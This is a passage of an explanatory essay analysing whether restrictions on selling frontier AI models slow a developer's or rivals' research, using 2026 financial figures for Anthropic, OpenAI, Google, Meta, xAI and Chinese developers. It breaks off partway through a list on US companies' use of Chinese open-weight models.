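# Whether restricting commercial deployment slows a rival's frontier AI development

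## What a commercial restriction is and what slowing a rival would mean

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American examples. Training is a very large computation, run on specialised chips over weeks or months, that adjusts billions of numbers (the model's parameters) until the model is good at the tasks the company wants it to do, such as writing, coding or mathematics. Commercial deployment means making the trained model available to paying or public users through an app, a subscription or a programming interface. Internal deployment means using it within the company, including for research on the next model. Some developers also publish the parameters, so that anyone can download and run the model, which is then called an open-weight model.

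In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) divide the AI business into four markets: companies, consumers, governments, and the developer itself. A developer can earn money indirectly from its own models, for instance by using them to target advertisements better. Gertz and Kilcrease define frontier AI as the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Frontier status is therefore relative, and a developer that stops training new models soon loses it, along with many of its customers.

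Developers use the same chips for research and for serving customers. Research compute is the chip time a developer spends on experiments, training and AI agents that do research, and serving compute is the chip time it spends answering customers' requests. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said in a podcast interview, transcribed as Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, that the company uses three families of chips interchangeably for model development, its employees' own use of the models and customers. It can move capacity between these uses at fairly short notice, but it reserves a minimum amount for model development, even when that makes customers harder to serve. Rao said that if the company told its employees to stop using its models, it could serve billions of dollars' worth of customers with the freed chips.

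AI developers usually spend more on compute for research than for serving customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third, by estimate, went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). For 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving compute, but called these figures somewhat speculative because they rely on press reports. Research's share was much larger at the Chinese developer Z.ai, which spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on serving in the first half of 2025.

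### Who restricts sales, and what they restrict

A commercial restriction is any limit, whoever imposes it, on whom a developer may sell a model to, or on where, when or for what use it may sell the model. The definition includes limits from any source because a lost sale costs the developer the same amount whoever prevented it. Who imposes the limit still matters, because that often determines whether competitors face it too and whether the developer can lift it when it starts to harm its business.

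Developers themselves restrict commercial access to their models. In 2025, Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf from its best models, a decision that came up in an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (The Singju Post, 2025).

Suppliers can also restrict a developer's commercial deployment, and some of them are competitors. Anthropic rents most of its chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell their own AI products. It warned investors in its IPO prospectus (S-1) that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. This would be an unusual commercial restriction, because a chip shortage would limit the developer's research as well as its sales.

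A government can restrict a company's commercial deployment by declining to buy from it as a customer, by stopping its sales to others as a regulator, or by asking it to limit a release without ordering it to. The US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two new Anthropic models (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

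Restrictions also differ in what they cover:

- **One model.** The White House's request to OpenAI concerned GPT-5.6 alone.
- **All of a developer's models.** The Defense Department attached its label to Anthropic as a company.
- **A class of customer.** Some developers refuse to sell to their competitors.
- **A country.** Gertz and Kilcrease recommend limiting Chinese AI firms' access to the American market where the security risk justifies it.
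- **A use.** A developer might, say, let a hospital use a model for paperwork but not for diagnosis.

A restriction that looks narrow on this list may still be expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*), so a developer barred from selling only its recent models would lose most of its revenue if customers did not switch to older ones. A limit on sales can also affect research. The June 2026 order applied to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, according to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models*, so it also restricted some internal deployment.

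### Three questions in one

Asking whether a restriction slows a rival can mean asking at least three things: whether it slows the developer it falls on, whether it slows that developer's competitors, and whether it slows the frontier, meaning the most advanced model available anywhere, even if only to its own developer's staff. People argue about all three at once, often without saying which they mean. When American officials held back American models in 2026, for example, critics objected that Chinese developers faced no such limit. That objection is about who leads, and it could be right even if the frontier advanced at the same pace as before.

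Suppose two equally advanced companies, Alder and Birch, each make a month's worth of progress every month. A government bars Alder from selling its newest models, and the lost income slows its research by a quarter. A year later, Alder has made nine months of progress and Birch has made twelve. The restriction has slowed Alder but not the frontier, because Birch now has the world's most advanced model and finished it as soon as it would have without the restriction. If some of Alder's customers had moved to Birch, and Birch had spent their money on chips that made its research a tenth faster, Birch would have made a little over thirteen months of progress, and the restriction would have sped up the frontier.

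The answer changes if Alder starts three months ahead and Birch works at its ordinary speed. Without the restriction, Alder's best model at the end of the year would have been fifteen months beyond Birch's starting point. With it, Alder makes nine months of progress and Birch makes twelve, so both finish twelve months beyond that point, and the frontier is three months behind where it would have been. The delay can't be longer than that in this example, because even if the government had shut down Alder's research completely, Birch would have caught up after three months and carried on at its usual pace. The time between one developer reaching a capability and another matching it is called the lag. When a restriction falls on the leader alone, it can't delay the frontier by more than the lag to the next developer.

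The cap holds only if Birch can make progress without Alder. If Birch makes much of its progress by copying Alder's models, slowing Alder also slows Birch, and the frontier can be delayed by more than Birch's lag behind Alder.

It also depends on Birch being free to sell. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports Anthropic's statement that applying the standard in the June 2026 order to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. Customers would then have no newer model to move to, and no developer would gain at another's expense. But the statement was about deployments, and whether research would halt too depends on how sales and research are connected.

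### How a restriction could reach research

The pace of a developer's research depends roughly on four things: its research compute, its researchers, their knowledge of which methods work, and how much help they get from AI. AI's share of the work is growing, and developers have built their plans around it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to speed up AI research, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A commercial restriction can raise or lower any of the four, in the ways described below.

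| Route | Restricted developer | Its competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Slower: less to spend on chips and salaries | No direct effect |
| Chips | Faster at first: spare serving compute can go to research | Slower, if new customers take up chips meant for research |
| Customers | Slower, if those who leave don't come back | Faster: new customers bring revenue |
| User data | Slower: fewer people use the model and reveal its faults | Faster, if those people use theirs instead |
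| Staff | Slower, if researchers leave or lose access to the best models | Faster, if they hire those researchers |
| Imitation | Little direct effect, though a lead lasts longer | Slower: less to copy |
| Competitors' reactions | Either way: less pressure to hurry, or more ground to make up | Either way: they may relax, or push to take the lead |

The table shows only the directions one would expect from the mechanism, and some of the effects may be tiny. Money is the most obvious route. The chip-industry analyst Dylan Patel has said that ten dollars spent on serving capacity can now bring in fifty dollars of revenue, and that a developer can put all the profit into training. A restriction could also affect funding from investors. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that government control over releases was "hugely bearish". A lower valuation makes it more expensive to raise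 money for chips.

How much a competitor gains depends on diversion, the share of a restricted seller's lost sales that goes to that competitor. Diversion is low if customers make do with an older model or none, and high if that competitor sells something nearly as good. Similarly, chips that a restricted developer can no longer afford won't necessarily go to a rival, because the leading developers are not the only buyers. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

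Imitation is the one route by which restricting one developer could be expected to slow the others directly. Competitors can study a public model and train their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. They can learn much less from a model that stays inside the company.

Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, credited part of AI's rapid progress to the "constant leapfrogging" among developers. If he is right, holding one developer back might ease the pressure on the others, but it might equally give them a chance to get ahead.

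### Lost revenue is not lost research

A company's research doesn't necessarily slow in proportion to its lost sales. Amodei illustrated this with a toy model of the industry in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A developer pays $100 billion for a year's compute before it knows how much customers will want. Half of the compute serves customers and brings in $150 billion, the other half trains new models, and the profit is $50 billion. If demand is weaker than expected, profit shrinks, but more of the compute goes to research and the developer trains stronger models. If demand is stronger than expected, profit rises and less compute is left for research.

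If a restriction removes a fifth of revenue in this example, or $30 billion, the remaining customers need $40 billion of compute instead of $50 billion. Research can use the other $60 billion, a fifth more than planned, while profit falls from $50 billion to $20 billion. Revenue is again down by a fifth the following year, but by then the developer has ordered less compute, say $80 billion. Split evenly, that gives research $40 billion, a fifth less than it would have had. This delay fits Amodei's explanation of why developers serve customers, which is that without revenue they couldn't raise money, sign compute deals or buy more compute the next year.

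Even research compute is only a rough proxy for research speed. Amodei described diminishing returns, where raising research's share of compute from 50% to 70%, 1.4 times as much, produces only a slightly better model. By the same logic, a developer that loses a fifth of its research compute should slow by somewhat less than a fifth.

Savings also make research less dependent on sales. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its prospectus and still had $131 billion, by Mowshowitz's reading. Its compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini, and at that rate the money would cover almost six years of compute without any sales. But its spending will rise, because the company has committed to more than $540 billion of future spending on compute and infrastructure. Its customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time, a mismatch described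 in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn 2026). A short restriction might therefore leave research unaffected, while a long one could force the company to choose between funding research and meeting its other commitments.

Developers often announce run-rate revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve and can differ from the revenue earned in a year. A company whose monthly sales climbed steadily from $1 billion to $3 billion over a year would report a run rate of $36 billion after earning about $24 billion. Similarly, a restriction that lowers the run rate by $6 billion for two months costs the developer $1 billion in revenue.

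Research speed needs a different measure, such as the dates when developers reach a given capability. Outsiders mostly see release dates, which a commercial restriction can delay without slowing research. If a government blocks the release of a finished model for six months, its developer will look six months slower judged by release dates, even if its researchers had the model throughout and lost no time.

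## How sales pay for research

A developer can only spend on research what it earns, raises or has saved. Over any period, its research spending equals the margin on its sales plus new capital, minus its other costs and whatever it adds to its cash:

*research = (revenue − cost of serving customers) + new capital − other costs − additions to cash*

New capital means money from investors and lenders. Other costs include marketing and administration. When a developer draws on its savings, the last term is negative, which leaves more money for research.

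Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $10 billion, spends $3 billion on serving customers and $2 billion on other costs, and raises $6 billion from investors. It spends $7 billion on research and saves the remaining $4 billion. If a restriction removes 30% of its sales, its revenue minus the cost of serving customers falls from $7 billion to $4.9 billion. The developer can still spend $7 billion on research if it saves only $1.9 billion. If the restriction also worries investors and they put in $3 billion instead of $6 billion, the developer has to draw $1.1 billion a year from its savings to keep research at $7 billion. In this example, the developer loses more money from investors ($3 billion) than from customers ($2.1 billion).

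### What Anthropic earns and spends

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as amended, gives the fullest public figures for any developer whose main business is selling models. Anthropic filed the prospectus on October 26 and added third-quarter figures in an amendment a week later.

| 2026, in billions of dollars | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
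| January to March | 4.7 | 3.4 | −1.7 |
| April to June | 11.6 | 5.6 | +1.0 |
| July to September | 17.0 | 9.9 | −0.6 |

These figures come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and from *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. The first quarter's compute bill and loss are the longer totals minus the later quarters. Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations.

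Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. Its total operating costs were $17.0 billion, so everything else, including serving customers, cost about $7.3 billion. Subtracting that from revenue of $16.3 billion leaves $9.0 billion, enough to pay for 93% of the research. The much larger net loss of $80.7 billion is misleading here because $72.4 billion of it came from changes in the accounting value of financial instruments, which cost Anthropic no cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*).

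In cash terms, Anthropic's sales paid for all of its research. By Mowshowitz's reading, its operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half after paying for research, and Sacra puts the figure for the first nine months at $6.6 billion. A company can report a loss and still have positive cash flow because some expenses, such as paying staff in shares, use no cash. Because customers have covered the running costs so far, Anthropic still has about $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised.

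Most of the revenue from a lost sale would have been available for research. Serving customers takes less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending, so that service used at most 18 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half. But a small restriction wouldn't necessarily reduce research spending. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Turning them all away would have reduced revenue by $1.7–2.3 billion, but its operations would still have brought in more cash than they used.

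### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic has signed contracts for far more compute than it uses now, and published totals vary widely. Forlini's range of $542–567 billion combines $417 billion of compute deals with $125–150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Forlini also mentions $125.2 billion of rent over a five-year lease and up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX. Adding these to that range gives $788–813 billion, which probably explains Mowshowitz's total of roughly $800 billion, although some of the items may overlap.

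The November amendment replaced both totals with an official one, $895.4 billion. The new total includes contracts Anthropic signed after September 30 and leases that haven't started. It leaves out another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Including those payments would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

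The payments are spread over almost two decades. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use that capacity.

About $213.8 billion of the total is less certain, because the contracts allow termination or depend on conditions such as a supplier finding the money to build. That flexibility would help little at first, because only $4.3 billion of the first year's payments fall under such contracts, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are easier to leave, because either company can end them on 90 days' notice once their initial periods run out in early 2027. They will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and Cape Fear Advisors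 expects Anthropic to give them up first.

### How long the money would last

At its first-half rate, Anthropic spends about $1.6 billion a month on research. With no sales, $131 billion would cover that spending for nearly seven years. The money would actually run out sooner, since even a company with no customers has some costs besides research.

The same money would run out much sooner if Anthropic used it to meet the commitments. After paying the $69.8 billion due by September 2027, Anthropic would have about $61 billion left. Its contracts require an average of about $116 billion a year from then until the end of 2030, so the remainder would last about six months.

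Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November 2026 stock market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Adding that to the $131 billion would extend funding for research at the first-half rate to about eleven years, but would extend coverage of the commitments only to about the end of 2028.

The two estimates differ so much because the commitments cover growth in compute. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year, and its contracts for the end of the decade call for nearly three times as much. If its sales stopped and its suppliers released it from those contracts, it could continue research at its present scale for years, but it couldn't triple its compute.

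For a frontier developer, that is still a serious loss. If its competitors triple their compute while its own stays the same, it will fall behind even if it cuts no experiments. The effect is also hard to see from outside, because the developer's research spending may end up lower than it would have been without ever falling.

Anthropic would need more money even without a restriction. At the third quarter's pace it would earn $68 billion in a year, slightly less than the $69.8 billion due under its contracts, and it also has to pay its staff. Even a restriction that only stopped sales growth would force it to use its savings, raise more capital or scale back its plans.

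### OpenAI depends on investors

By contrast, OpenAI had $13.1 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs in 2025. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) first reported these audited figures, which the Financial Times then verified. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development and $5.7 billion on marketing, according to *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the accounts.

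OpenAI's costs other than research came to $14.8 billion in 2025, $1.7 billion more than its revenue. On this measure, its sales contributed nothing to research, and investors paid for all of it. If OpenAI had sold nothing and somehow avoided every cost except research, its operating loss would have been slightly smaller.

Investors in OpenAI were paying for the growth they expected from its customers. Revenue had more than tripled from its 2024 level of $3.7 billion. The company ended 2025 with about $25 billion in cash, only a little more than that year's operating loss of $20.9 billion. It then raised $122 billion in early 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. A restriction that made investors doubt its growth before that round could have harmed its research much more than the lost sales would have.

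More recent figures suggest that OpenAI still needs outside money. It has told investors that it will spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure by 2030. In June, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was preparing to list at a target valuation of $1 trillion. By October, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), press reports put the listing in 2027 and said OpenAI was raising at least $30 billion to fund itself until then. The same restriction could therefore affect Anthropic's research mostly through its customers and OpenAI's mostly through its investors.

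### How a restriction can cut capital first

Investors pay for future sales, so they can react to a restriction before it has cost a developer much revenue. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, selling about 6.7% of the company. If a restriction had lowered its valuation by a fifth, the same stake would have raised $52 billion, or $13 billion less. Losing a fifth of that quarter's sales would have cost it $2.3 billion.

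Some contracts tie funding to sales. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic conditional on revenue targets. That is about three times what Anthropic spent on research in the first half of 2026, so missing the targets could cost it far more than the lost sales. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract, so outsiders can't tell how much its sales would have to fall to miss them.

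Chip suppliers also lend to the developers they supply. Broadcom, which designs chips, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt instead of cash for chip rent. The debt normally carries 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the amount owed. The rate on new debt rises to 13% during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". This arrangement lets Anthropic use chips years before paying for them, but Broadcom has to believe that future sales will cover the debt.

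Others have lent or invested on a similar scale. Bulusu (2026) reported in *Major US banks back $63bn facility for Anthropic's compute usage* that Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley arranged $63 billion of financing for Anthropic's compute. Seven of Anthropic's suppliers, including Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed to buy $26.0 billion of its shares alongside the November listing, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

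A restriction could reduce a developer's compute even if the developer has plenty of cash. Some companies building data centres for Anthropic must borrow to do so, and their lenders have to consider whether Anthropic will be able to pay its rent. Anthropic warned investors that if such financing became unavailable, its suppliers might deliver capacity late, at a higher price or not at all. One $34.9 billion contract, with the cloud company Lambda, ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building.

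Restricting a developer's sales does much less to its investor funding once it has raised the money. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November can sell them to someone else, but they can't get their $81.3 billion back from the company. The same restriction would have been more dangerous a month earlier, when Anthropic was still trying to sell those shares, and it would be more dangerous for a developer that needs to raise money soon, as OpenAI does.

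### Do release controls lower valuations?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that each week of delay shortens the period in which a new model earns a premium. A developer can charge more for a model while nobody else sells one as good. In autumn 2026, for example, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens (pieces of text) for Fable 5.1 and $4 for Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1 may also cost more to run, so the difference may not all be extra profit.

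Suppose that competitors will match a new model 26 weeks after it is ready, whether or not its developer has released it. If sales would have been steady, delaying release by a week costs the developer just under 4% of the premium. If sales would have climbed steadily from zero, the same delay costs about 7.5%, because sales have less time to climb before competitors catch up. A 13-week delay costs half the premium if sales are steady and three quarters if they climb.

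Ball's argument is weaker if the government also delays competitors, because the period in which the model earns a premium may then start later without getting shorter. Investors who want a return of 15% a year would still lose something by waiting, since profits that arrive six months late are worth about 7% less to them today. That is small compared with losing half of the premium, so the cost of a delay depends mainly on whether competitors can use the time to catch up.

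Paul Kedrosky worries that government control over releases is bad for valuations. Such control could lower valuations by creating uncertainty as well as by causing delays. An investor who can't predict when a developer will be allowed to sell its next model may want a lower share price to compensate for the risk, even if the government never delays a release.

Investors' behaviour in 2026 gives these arguments little clear support. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in its February funding round and $965 billion in May, although the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk between those dates. In the third quarter, just after the June export-control order, Anthropic recorded a $21.9 billion charge for changes in the value of notes and similar instruments. It attributed the charge mainly to notes that convert into shares, which had become more valuable as the company did.

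In November, Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, above the $70–78 range it had proposed. They closed at $97 on their first day, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion, according to *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026).

But Anthropic's sales also grew quickly, and investors might have valued it even more highly without the restrictions. A better test is how much they paid for each dollar of sales. In May, the company's valuation was about 20 times its run-rate revenue of $47 billion. By the end of October, Sacra estimated run-rate revenue at $80 billion. The November offer price valued Anthropic at 14 times that figure counting only existing shares, or 19 times including shares promised to employees, Amazon and others. The wider count is probably closer to how investors valued the company in May. With that count, the first day's closing price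 valued Anthropic at about 22 times run-rate revenue. Whether investors were paying less per dollar of sales than in May therefore depends on the price and share count used.

Investors had other reasons to become cautious. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second, and that price cuts and discounts reduced its sales by about $600 million between the two quarters. In early November, some investors were considering a valuation of $1.5 trillion, down from about $2 trillion, according to a Reuters report cited in AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). Mowshowitz attributed the weak quarter mainly to unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI.

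Financing also became more expensive for companies that have no models to release. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, paid about one percentage point more on its newest loan in autumn 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The data-centre company Firmus withdrew a planned $5 billion listing. OpenAI may therefore have delayed its listing more because of the market than because of the White House's request over GPT-5.6.

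None of this rules out a moderate effect. Anthropic had no public share price in June, so it is hard to separate the order's effect from that of other events in the following months. Investors may also have treated the 2026 restrictions as temporary. Kedrosky was worried about permanent government control over release dates, which could affect valuations much more.

### What economists have found in other industries

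Economists have studied whether companies do more research when they expect a larger market, and whether they do more when they have more cash. These studies are not about AI, but they give some idea of how large the effects can be.

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, studied the American drug industry. A good new drug creates its own sales, which would make a simple comparison of sales with research misleading, so they used the ageing of the baby boom generation. As that generation aged, the market grew for drugs that middle-aged people take and shrank for drugs that young people take. They sorted drugs approved between 1970 and 2000 into about thirty categories and estimated how population change had altered the potential market for each. A 1% larger market led to about 4% more new drugs, not counting generic copies.

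Later work found a much weaker response. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon, Scott Morton and colleagues, 2015) estimated that a 1% larger market led to 0.23% more new drugs. If a restriction permanently removed a fifth of a developer's expected market, the earlier estimate would imply 59% fewer new products, and the later one 5% fewer.

It isn't clear that either number applies to AI. The drug studies compare categories of drugs, and some of the extra research on one category may have replaced research on another. Similarly, a developer that can't sell its models to hospitals might do less medical research and more research on coding, with little change in its overall pace. Demographic change is also slow and predictable, while a government can impose or lift a restriction within weeks. The biggest difference is probably that a drug company can't use an unapproved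 drug to discover the next one, whereas an AI developer can use an unreleased model in its own research. This gives the developer a reason to keep improving its models even when it can't sell them.

Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, studied more than 1,300 listed American high-technology companies from 1990 to 2004, a period that included the dot-com boom and bust. Young companies spent more on research when they had more cash flow and when they raised more money by selling shares. Neither had a significant effect at mature companies. The estimates for young companies were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the 1990s boom in research spending.

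The finding about share sales supports the idea that a restriction can slow research by discouraging investors. But a company with good prospects tends to have more cash, more willing investors and more research worth doing, so it is hard to separate their effects. Brown, Fazzari and Petersen used statistical methods to do so, but such methods cannot do this perfectly.

OpenAI and Anthropic are young companies too, but most young companies in the 1990s were far smaller and had little to fall back on when their income dropped. Anthropic has enough cash to pay for years of research at its present scale, so its position is closer to that of the companies with cash reserves in *Cash Holdings and R&D Smoothing* (Brown and Petersen, 2011). The paper estimates that, during the boom and bust between 1998 and 2002, companies likely to have trouble raising money used their reserves to remove about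 75% of the swings that their research spending would otherwise have had. This protection lasts only as long as the cash does, and OpenAI's cash at the end of 2025 would have lasted little more than a year at that year's rate of losses.

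## Developers that can pay for research without selling models

Restricting sales does little harm to a developer that can fund its research from other sources. Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising, a few start-ups have raised billions of dollars before selling anything, and several Chinese developers get funding from a parent company, the state or the stock market.

### Companies with another business

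Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a net profit of about $132 billion in 2025 after paying for its own research. Its revenue was $403 billion, nearly three quarters of it from advertising. The profit would cover Anthropic's research for almost seven years at the early 2026 rate of spending. Google does sell access to its models and would lose significant revenue under a ban, but its managers could choose to replace that money with advertising income.

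Meta depends on model sales even less. It earned about 98% of its $201 billion revenue in 2025 from advertising, and between 2023 and 2025 it gave away its Llama models as open-weight downloads. Meta makes money from its models indirectly, for example by using them to choose advertisements better, which is the internal market that Gertz and Kilcrease describe. A government could ban Meta from selling models without reducing that income.

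Having money doesn't guarantee good research. Meta's problem in 2025, for example, was not caused by lost sales. Developers found Llama 4 disappointing when Meta released it that April, and two months later Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive joined Meta to run a new research group.

A restriction can still affect these companies in two ways. First, it can cover a use that matters to the main business. Google puts AI-written answers at the top of its search results, so an order against using a model in search would affect its advertising. Second, it can make shareholders less patient. Meta's shares fell 11% in a day in October 2025 after the company raised its spending plans, and a ban on selling models would give investors another reason to complain. Meta's other shareholders could do little beyond complaining, because Mark Zuckerberg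 controls most of the votes.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, is in a weaker position. SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Bloomberg reported that xAI used up $7.8 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2025 and had revenue of only $107 million in the third quarter. Reuters put SpaceX's own 2025 profit, before interest, tax and depreciation, at about $8 billion. On those figures, SpaceX's profit from rockets and satellites could barely have covered xAI's cash needs, even if none of it had gone to anything else.

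SpaceX has since begun renting chips to Anthropic. At full delivery, the rent comes to about $37 billion a year, more than twice SpaceX's total revenue in 2025. If a restriction on Anthropic's sales led it to give up the contracts, SpaceX, which owns xAI, could lose a great deal of income. But SpaceX would also get the chips back and could use them to train Grok.

### Start-ups with money and no product

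Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with the stated plan of building a single product, a safe superintelligent AI. The company had raised $3 billion by April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion, and it had nothing on sale. Other well-known researchers have also raised money before selling a product. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in July 2025, three months before its first product. In 2026, Yann LeCun's AMI Labs and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence each raised about $1 billion.

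A limit on current sales can't slow a company that has none. Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the gap between such a company and the large developers is smaller in resources left for research than in total funding, because the large developers spend much of their compute on serving customers and split their researchers' time among many products.

All the money Safe Superintelligence had raised by April 2025 would have paid for less than two months of research at the rate Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026. A start-up on that budget can test new ideas, one of which might matter more than scale, but it can't train many models as large as those of the leading developers.

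These companies also depend on future sales, because their investors expect to own part of a very profitable business one day. A six-month ban on releases would not change that expectation, but a permanent ban on selling the most capable models would remove the reason to invest, and the companies would be unable to raise their next funding round.

### Who pays for Chinese research

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, paid for its early work through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. DeepSeek first took outside money in June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang kept control by leading the round himself and repeatedly told investors that the aim was still artificial general intelligence.

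DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more in a second round that autumn, some of it from state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Company records list the internet firm Tencent, the battery maker CATL and two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, among the investors (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, 2026). The two rounds together would pay for more than a year of research at Anthropic's first-half spending rate.

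Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is closer to Google in that its online shops and cloud business bring in the money for its AI work. In February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, relies on private investors, including Alibaba. Its founder told staff at the end of 2025 that the company held more than 10 billion yuan in cash and was in no hurry to go public.

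Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their accounts are public. *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%* (李, 2026) summarises Z.ai's half-year results, and *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源* (卜, 2026) summarises MiniMax's.

| First half of 2026, in millions of dollars | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 142 | 117 |
| Revenue minus cost of sales | 38 | 21 |
| Research and development | 317 | 297 |
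| Share of research that sales could cover | 12% | 7% |

(The Z.ai figures are converted at 6.72 yuan to the dollar.) Investors paid for nearly all the research at both companies, even before counting marketing and administration. If every customer had left in January, each company would have needed to find only about a tenth more money for research.

Z.ai's run-rate revenue reached $1.6 billion in August, up from $1 billion in early July, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). MiniMax's run-rate revenue passed $800 million the same month, according to its founder in ifeng's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026). At the August pace and first-half margins, Z.ai's sales would cover about three fifths of its first-half research spending, and MiniMax's about a quarter. Restricting commercial deployment could therefore matter to Z.ai in 2027, though it would have meant almost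 nothing in early 2026.

For now Z.ai has plenty of cash. In July it sold new shares at HK$1,588 each and raised about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion), enough to fund six years of research at the rate it spent in the first half of the year. At January's offer price of HK$116.20, the same shares would have raised HK$2.3 billion. On the first trading day after Washington's June order against Anthropic's models, Z.ai released a new open-weight model and its shares rose more than 30%, Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. Nobody can say how much of the jump was due to the order and how much to the model, but the restriction on an American developer may have helped a Chinese one raise money for research.

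### Barring Chinese models from the American market

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They were Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which posted the report, and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Their staff spent seven months on it and collected documents and briefings from the home-rental site Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

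The three companies gave the committees detailed evidence of use:

- **Airbnb** runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- **DoorDash** had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
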